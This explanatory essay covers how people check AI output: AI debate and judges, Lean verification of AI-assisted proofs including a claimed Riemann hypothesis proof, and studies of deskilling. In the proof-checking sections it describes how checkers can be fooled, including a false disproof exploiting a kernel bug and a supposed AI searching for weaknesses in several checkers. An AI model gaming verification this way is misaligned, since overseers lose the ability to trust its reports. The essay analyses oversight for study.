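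AI systems can also judge debates. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people were right 58% of the time after reading one. Someone who only wants the right answer would do better to ask one of those models than to judge a debate. The paper's title says that debate helps people and not weaker AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

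A supervisor has a harder task, because the system being supervised may be better than every available checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of oversight methods in four games. Debate caught the stronger system most often at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as that system grew stronger.

The main objection to AI checkers is that, like a second chatbot, they may share the mistakes they are meant to catch. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 40 are wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten, regardless of the system's weaknesses, lets four through. If the checker has learned the same misconceptions and shares half of the errors, it misses those 20 and two of the others, letting through 22 with verdicts that look just as confident. Liu, Li and colleagues make this objection to all methods in which AI evaluates AI without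 an outside standard.

Using different models as judges should help, and Carro and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic and had them discuss a debate in groups of seven. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in groups of different models and fell from 51% to 48% in groups made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the groups of copies, a minority with the right answer yielded more often than a minority with the wrong one. But the researchers had planted these false beliefs, and models from different companies may share false beliefs that nobody planted.

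A checker can also refuse to pass anything that it can't break down. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can turn the reasoning into steps that a judge can check separately. Proof checkers apply the same idea much more strictly in mathematics. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, an AI model gave 59 right answers and Theoria sorted them like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
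|---|---|---|
| Certified | 33 | 1 |
| Declined | 26 | 5 |

The answers that Theoria certified were more reliable than the rest, although a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A user who accepted only certified answers would have accepted 34, one of which was wrong. But they would have had no verdict on almost half of the questions, and 26 of the 31 answers that Theoria did not certify were right.

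## Two mathematical proofs their finders could not check by reading

Mathematicians can go further than Theoria did, because every step of a mathematical proof can be written out for a computer to check. In 2026 this helped confirm two proofs that the people who obtained them couldn't check by reading. Liam Price couldn't check his because he had no training in the field. Levent Alpöge was an expert in it, but his proof was about 17 million lines long.

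### A 60-year-old problem and one prompt

Price, who was 23, and Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, had been giving ChatGPT open problems since late 2025, taken from a website that lists conjectures by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how, on an idle Monday in April 2026, Price gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing the problem's history. A single prompt produced a solution that looked right to him.

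The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. The set 4, 6, 9 is primitive, but it would not be if 12 were added, because 4 and 6 both divide 12. Erdős gave every primitive set a score, which is the sum of 1/(*a* × log *a*) over all the numbers *a* in the set, using the natural logarithm. The set 4, 6, 9 scores 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.32. The set of all prime numbers scores about 1.64, and the Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher.

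Sets that contain only large numbers have lower scores. Problem 1196 asks whether the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed, *x*, grows. According to heise's *Creative solution*, the best earlier upper limit, also by Lichtman, was about 40% above 1. The new proof shows that the gap between the highest possible score and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/log *x*, so squaring *x* halves the proof's limit on the gap.

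The main idea is easier to follow than the problem's age suggests. Suppose you start with 36, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3, and remove its four prime factors one at a time in random order. After two removals you are at 4 with probability 1/6, at 9 with probability 1/6 and at 6 with probability 4/6. You can never pass through two members of a primitive set, because every number you reach divides all the earlier ones. The chances of passing through the members therefore cannot add up to more than 1. The rest of the proof weights the removals so that the chance of passing through each number is close to its term in Erdős's score. The score therefore can't be much above 1 either.

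Mathematicians already knew the tools for this proof. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and that they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The chess masters who missed a shorter mate made a similar mistake.

### Who could tell that the answer was right

Price could do little to check the proof himself. Trying examples would not have helped, because the problem is about what happens as *x* grows without limit, and scoring even a million sets by computer would not settle that.

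He sent the answer to Barreto, who realised it was special and told experts about it. Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture himself, called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter version that brings out the main idea. The proof has also passed Lean, a program that mechanically tests every step of a proof written in a formal language.

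An expert had to check the proof because proofs in ordinary language always leave out steps. A reader has to decide whether each gap is routine or hides a mistake, and a badly written proof has more gaps. Lichtman knew the area well enough to fill them in, but Price would have had trouble telling a harmless gap from a fatal one.

Experts also had to judge whether the answer was new, because checking that it was correct would not show this. In autumn 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Tao and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published.

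Tao also warns about survivor bias. People run AI models on these problems thousands of times, and the public mostly hears about the successes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that these attempts produce 1,000 convincing proofs, of which 20 are right. Any one of them then has a 2% chance of being right. If a student like Barreto passes on all the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, experts receive 118 proofs, about one in six of them right. Someone with moderate training can therefore save experts a great deal of time without being able to confirm that a proof is right.

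### A proof without a paper

Alpöge is a number theorist at Anthropic. On 20 November 2026 he announced that, working with the company's AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous problem in mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which takes in one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and gives out another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros matter because they determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, an estimate of this size is off by at most about 550.

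Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments explaining them. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

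Alpöge had guided Claude for months and knew far more about his problem than Price did about his. But he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he too needed more than his own reading to know that it was right.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone or something has checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as a miniature example, and in Lean it takes one line:

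```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and the `:=` is the formal statement, and the part after the `:=` is the proof. Here `rfl` (for "reflexivity") means that both sides are the same once Lean computes them. Lean can treat 2 as the number after the number after 0, and it has two rules for addition. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after *b* gives the number after what you get by adding *b*. So 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0. Since 2 + 0 is 2, 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4.

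Lean turns what the author typed into a proof object, a complete record that omits no steps. A small program called the kernel then checks this record and accepts it only if every step follows the rules. The check is the same whether the author found the proof by hard work, by luck or by asking a chatbot. If the line had ended in 5, the two sides would not have matched and the kernel would have rejected it.

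Serious proofs build on Mathlib instead of starting from counting. Hales puts this shared library at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, contributed by more than 700 people. People used to translate proofs into formal language themselves, which took about 20 work-years for one famous theorem about packing spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

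All proofs rest on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean's users normally allow three, including one that lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. But anyone can add another:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem nonsense : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

Lean accepts this, because the theorem really does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms nonsense` gives the trick away by listing `shortcut`.

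### Buzzard's four questions

The manual for Lean classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, along with code that deliberately tries to mislead the user. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to deal with them eight days before Alpöge's announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He set out four questions that people should ask before they believe such a proof. One day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

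| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
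| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof file |

Matching a formal statement to the intended theorem can be surprisingly hard. Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. His version is false because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

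The Riemann hypothesis is much easier. In Mathlib, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported on this work well before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

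Compiling the code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recommends running such code in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete the user's files.

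To check whether the code proves the right statement, the communities made a separate file that contains the statement and relies only on Mathlib. A program called Comparator then compares this file with the submitted proof. According to the instructions reproduced on ecosyste.ms, it checks that everything the statement depends on is the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Without this comparison, a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could change the meaning of a theorem that looks normal.

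### Which checks a novice could repeat

Unlike a juror or a patient, a person with no mathematical training could repeat some of the most important checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the complete proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download and lists the commands to type, with nothing to compile. The fastest checker, con-leche, needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on a machine running 64 threads. An ordinary laptop is less powerful than this, but a novice could rent such a machine by the hour.

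The novice could also check that they had the right file. Sutherland lists its fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character in the file would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the novice would only have to run the program and compare the two strings.

Interpreting the result may be harder. When Sutherland ran the versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36, both declined the proof because they were too old to handle one kind of definition it uses. Neither had found an error, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Another checker hit its time limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them when he raised the limit. A novice who had followed the instructions for the wrong version might have concluded that the proof had failed.

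Someone who understands both Mathlib's zeta function and the one Riemann wrote about has to compare the definitions to check that they match. A novice can't check this by running a command. The people who put the zeta function into Mathlib also used the theory they had built to prove a well-known theorem about primes. This is some indirect evidence that the definition is right, since a wrong one would probably have interfered with the proof, but a novice has to take an expert's word for that as well.

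Someone who cannot check a proof by reading it can still test one of its consequences. Maier reports that someone combined Alpöge's proof with an existing one to get Robin's inequality. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of any whole number *n* above 5,040 is less than about 1.781 × *n* × log(log *n*). The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880, so the inequality holds for that number. One exception would have shown that something was wrong, but mathematicians had tried vast numbers of cases before the proof existed, so another success adds almost no evidence that the proof is correct.

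### Passing the checks with a false or empty result

In July 2026, Lean accepted a proof of something false. Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says that the Lean team fixed the bug one hour after receiving a report of it.

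The disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because of a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only people with an old copy were at risk. Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too.

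The spare car had been repaired the week before, but Paulson is right that two checkers are not automatically twice as safe. If each would accept a particular false proof one time in 1,000, and their bugs are unrelated, both would accept it one time in a million. But a third checker, lean4lean, used a method copied from the official kernel to handle certain definitions and had the same bug, so its agreement would have added nothing on this point. The calculation also assumes that nobody is looking for bugs. An AI system that searches for a weakness in each checker can build one proof that exploits both.

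The Lean team responded by adding more checkers. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that its method is sound if ordinary set theory is. Con-ron is a version of con-leche in another programming language, so a bug in one language's software is unlikely to affect both. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks on a proof that Claude had helped to produce. Claude's involvement is less worrying because Lean's own kernel had checked con-leche's soundness proof, and the Riemann proof also passed checkers that Claude had not written.

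More checkers don't help if the proof is of the wrong statement. Suppose a library defined its own "zeta function" that always gave the value 1. This function would have no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros lay where Riemann said would be trivially true, and every kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it. Sonny made seven tiny Lean files, of which five appeared to show that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of these six, and another failed when a checker went through the proof again. The other three passed every automated check, and only a person who read the statements and definitions could catch them.

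Sometimes the formal statement is a different result. Buzzard looked at 290 of OpenAI's papers that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

A correct formal statement may also answer a less interesting question than people expected. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for a million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster proved the version without an outside force.

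### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A paper and its Lean code can have the same main theorem but prove it differently. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more, and asked it to turn the proof into Lean code. The proof used an incorrect factorization, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

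You can see the mistake by setting *x* to 0, which makes the original expression 1 and the supposed equivalent −1. The correct version is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which ChatGPT used in its Lean code, and the code passed. A user who saw only that the code had passed would have thought the faulty proof was right.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this is a natural result of how the translation works. An AI system writes Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

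They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One step in the paper puts an upper limit on the size of a result using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. The Lean theorem is weaker, so it does not confirm the step as written. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the limit and the method used to prove it.

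They accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is true, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. But a reader can't assume that the paper's intermediate results are also right. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use one of those results in other work, since the Lean code may not contain it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts. People can still check a particular translation, as the paper shows, although the work was slow even with ChatGPT's help.

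The Riemann proof did not have this problem because there was no paper that could differ from it. The problem will arise when somebody writes a readable version. Readers will know that the hypothesis is true, but they will still have to check whether the explanation is right.

### Whether certainty is enough

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

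Hardwig would probably allow Friedman to say that he knows them "vicariously". But Hardwig's chains of trust end with a person who has the evidence, and two days after the announcement nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. People did have evidence that several programs had checked every step. This is an excellent reason to believe the hypothesis, though it doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. "Authority" also seems too broad a word for this evidence, because a sceptic can rerun the programs but not an expert's judgment.

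In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first because its proof was written for people to read. The Navier-Stokes result came second. Its general strategy was clear, but its paper still needed proper writing. Alpöge's Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. All three results had Lean proofs, so Tao's order reflects how well people understood them, not how certain people could be of them.

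Mathematicians differ in how much they mind being unable to check a proof by reading it. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. Maier calls it a body of explanations that others can build on, as well as a collection of true statements. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" the whole discipline, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

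Some uses of a theorem require only that it be true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading Alpöge's code. Whoever derived Robin's inequality did not need to understand the proof either. But someone has to understand a proof's new methods before they can be used elsewhere. Once Tao and Lichtman had worked out the idea in Price's proof, they began to see other uses for it, including what Tao called a new way to think about large numbers. If Lean had certified the raw output and nobody had read it, Price would still have had his theorem, but the idea might have gone unnoticed.

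A readable proof can still be wrong, though. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof was less trustworthy than Alpöge's, even though nobody could read Alpöge's.

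People have started to work through Alpöge's proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and explains how they fit together. According to the paper, the main difficulty is a single estimate about sums over primes, and the rest follows from it by methods mathematicians already understand. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

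### Programs with a written specification

Proof checkers can also verify that a program always does what its specification requires. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) discusses the growing importance of specifications with Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

The method works best when the specification is short. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had AI agents write a very fast program for a children's counting game. Players count upwards but say "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The program has 1,053 lines of assembly language, which very few people can read, and one Lean theorem covers every byte it prints. The rules of the game fit in a sentence, so a novice can judge whether the specification is right, at least when it is stated in ordinary language, and leave the checker to verify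 the program.

Most useful software has no such specification. Python is one of the most popular programming languages, but its manual gives little detail about unusual cases, and in practice the meaning of Python code is whatever a program called CPython does with it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy 4,071 of CPython's functions into Lean and prove things about the copies. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

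Those proofs are about the Lean copies. To connect the proofs to the real program, the agents ran each copy and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. This is good evidence that they behave alike, but not proof, because they could still differ on an untested input.

Medicine is further from having the specifications that a proof checker needs. A programmer could prove in Lean that a dosing program never recommends more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol a day. The theorem would hold for every patient, including the woman who takes warfarin, but it would not prove that 4,000 mg was a safe limit for her. To prove that, somebody would first have to define exactly what makes a dose safe for a person with her liver, weight and clotting results, and a doctor would have to judge whether the definition was right.

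## Learners and doctors who hand the practice to AI

Doctors learn to judge whether a dose is safe for a particular patient by making many such judgments. If AI systems take over that practice, fewer people may be able to check their output. Researchers have looked for this effect in people learning about a new topic, in students and in working doctors, with mixed results.

### Learning from a summary or from web pages

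Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They expected people who read a summary to learn less deeply, because those people don't have to find sources and fit them together (Digital Scholarship, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025).

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some researched the subject with Google and others with ChatGPT before writing their advice. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same information either as links to websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the third, everyone used Google to learn about healthier living, but some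 saw ordinary search results and others saw Google's AI Overview.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning than people who used web search, and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more alike. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that these raters found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. According to Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, such advice was less persuasive even when the underlying facts were identical.

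These accounts give the direction of the differences but not their size. Size matters here because even small differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. If the 1,104 people in the first experiment were split evenly, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations would have been significant, and that could be too small to matter to someone planting a garden.

The measures are also weak evidence of how well people can check gardening advice, because nobody had to find a mistake in someone else's. People who have just read a tidy summary may write less because they see little to add. People who choose among links will read different pages, so their advice will vary more even if none of them has learned more. The summary readers did notice that they had learned less, though, even though chatbots often leave people feeling that they understand.

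Adding links to the summaries did not help much. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that when about 800 people in an experiment used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four clicked on any of the links. The participants were paid the same however good their advice was, so people with more at stake might click more often. But the main results also held for topics that mattered to the participants personally.

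### What students can do without the chatbot

In a stricter test, people solve new problems without the AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted AI help with mathematics. These students did better during practice, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had the AI. A tutoring version that supported students in stages avoided most of the harm.

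Another study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. The researchers didn't randomly assign students to use AI, so they can attribute these changes to it only if the marks of users and non-users would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

Other results are neutral or positive. Sheer Karny and colleagues found that AI improved people's decisions while they had it, and detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, each of which found that language models generally helped students learn. But higher scores are evidence of what students can do alone only if they took the test without a chatbot.

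*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials (955 participants) of language models that tailored learning to the student. On average, students who used them scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find an effect anywhere between a fall to the 21st percentile and a rise to the 97th. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

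Some of that variation probably comes from how the systems work. Bastani's tutor did far less harm than unrestricted help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people recommend exercises with help from an AI system. Some saw an explanation of why its choice was right, and others saw an explanation of why it was better than the choice they would probably have made. The second group did better afterwards without help. In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues described earlier, people learned most from a system that gave hints.

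In all three cases, the more useful system dealt with the learner's own attempt or likely mistake. But Buçinca's result compares two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either was better than practising without AI.

### Polish doctors who found fewer growths

Experienced people might also lose a skill they already have, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

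In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI at four Polish centres, either in the three months before the centres introduced AI or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the drop was probably not just chance.

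The analysis allowed for the patients' age and sex, which was important because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. But the researchers were comparing different patients at different times. If the clinics had also become busier, for instance, hurried doctors might have missed more growths even without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

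Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for marks on the screen, and so looked less carefully when there were none. The patients would have been just as badly off, but a reminder might fix a lapse of attention, while a lost skill would need retraining.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same doctors over a longer period. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) that was 5 mm or larger:

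| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps with AI. Their higher detection rate in the last phase than at the start is not good evidence that they kept part of this improvement, because the three of the seven who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 examinations between them in that phase. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before AI, this change in who did the examinations would still have raised the group's rate to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' adjusted analysis also found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

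The trial only partly contradicts the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. A drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a drop of four or five percentage points is possible. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the doctors had agreed to take part, so they may have been more careful than usual.

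Doctors still need their unaided skill when AI is available, because they need it to catch the AI's mistakes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the question "who cares if more cancer is identified" and answered that an unsupervised AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale. A doctor who looks only where the system points can reject a false alarm but will not find a growth that the system has missed.

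### Employers who stop training

Hospitals still need a doctor to perform a colonoscopy, but in some office jobs AI can do most of what a junior employee used to do. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that each employer can save money by no longer training beginners, even though all employers will later need experienced people to check the AI's work. The title compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture that is ruined when every herder adds more animals.

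Economists have long known that firms have too little reason to teach skills that workers can take to a competitor. Lovett argues that firms used to train people anyway, because they needed beginners to do routine work and the beginners learned by doing it.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a firm spends £100,000 training an analyst whose skills will be worth £300,000 to all the firms in the profession. Many analysts leave, so the firm that trains them gets back only £90,000 on average from their skills. It still gains £30,000 per trainee if each one does £40,000 worth of routine work during training. If AI can do that work for almost nothing, the firm loses about £10,000 on every trainee and has a reason to stop training them, although the profession would still gain £200,000 from each one.

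If firms cut entry-level jobs, the resulting shortage of experts would take years to appear, because today's experts started their careers long ago. Lovett estimates that if the cuts began in 2023, the shortage would appear between 2030 and 2045. Lovett presents this as a prediction to test and does not claim that any profession has already run short.

### Whether the argument's assumptions hold

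The first assumption is that AI replaces the work beginners learn from. Lovett cites an American payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. This is the pattern to expect if Lovett is right, and the study controlled for shocks to individual firms. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years after generative AI arrived. Job figures also don't measure how much the remaining beginners are learning.

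Beginners must also have no good alternative to learning on the job. The alternatives vary between professions. The law requires supervised practice in medicine, so hospitals can't just stop training doctors. Lovett expects the problem to be worse in software, financial analysis and legal research, which have fewer such rules.

Lovett says less about how pay would change. If experts became scarce, their pay would rise, and more people would be willing to fund their own training or accept low wages while they learned. Firms could also offer training in return for a promise to stay. These responses would weaken Lovett's argument, but they might come too late if training an expert takes ten years and pay rises only once the shortage has begun.

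The argument also assumes that AI will continue to need experts to check its work, and Lovett acknowledges that reliable autonomous systems would create a different problem. In mathematics, proof-checking software already does part of the checking, as it did with Alpöge's proof, though experts still have to vet the formal statements. Few other professions have anything like this software, so the assumption is more likely to hold for them.

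Finally, the argument depends on AI use leaving people less able to catch its mistakes. Lovett treats as established that doing well with AI is different from being able to do well alone. The Norwegian trial supports this distinction, because the less experienced doctors' improvement disappeared when they lost the tool. But they were no worse than before, so the trial does not support the stronger claim that using AI reduces skill.

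Lovett also cites an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI system's recommendations, yet participants kept following bad advice. Lovett takes this as a sign that they lacked deep knowledge. It could equally mean that they trusted the system more than their own judgment. In that case, more training in the subject might not help, although practice at overruling a system might.

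Lovett suggests that employers could have beginners work without AI before using it, and that professions could regularly test their members without it. Another possibility is to require doctors to engage actively with the AI's reasoning. In a trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses became more accurate when the workflow required this, but the result does not show that they would later do better without the AI.

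### Testing whether people can still check alone

Trattner has proposed a way to measure what people keep after using AI to check claims. In the proposed experiment, everyone first judges some claims without AI. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four kinds of practice:

| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict before making their own judgment |
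| Evidence first | Study the evidence and make a judgment before seeing the same verdict |
| Practice without AI | Check similar claims themselves |
| No extra practice | Do something unrelated for the same length of time |

One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The claims have to be new because people might simply remember the old answers. Trattner then calculates two quantities:

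*transfer effect* = later accuracy after AI practice − later accuracy after another activity

*tool-removal cost* = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now

Researchers measure the second quantity straight after practice by randomly choosing which new claims people may use the AI for. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it and 60% after no extra practice. The transfer effect is then zero compared with practice without AI, but 10 percentage points compared with no extra practice. If people are also 20 points more accurate while they have the AI, Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to practice without AI, because they keep no more accuracy than that practice would have given them.

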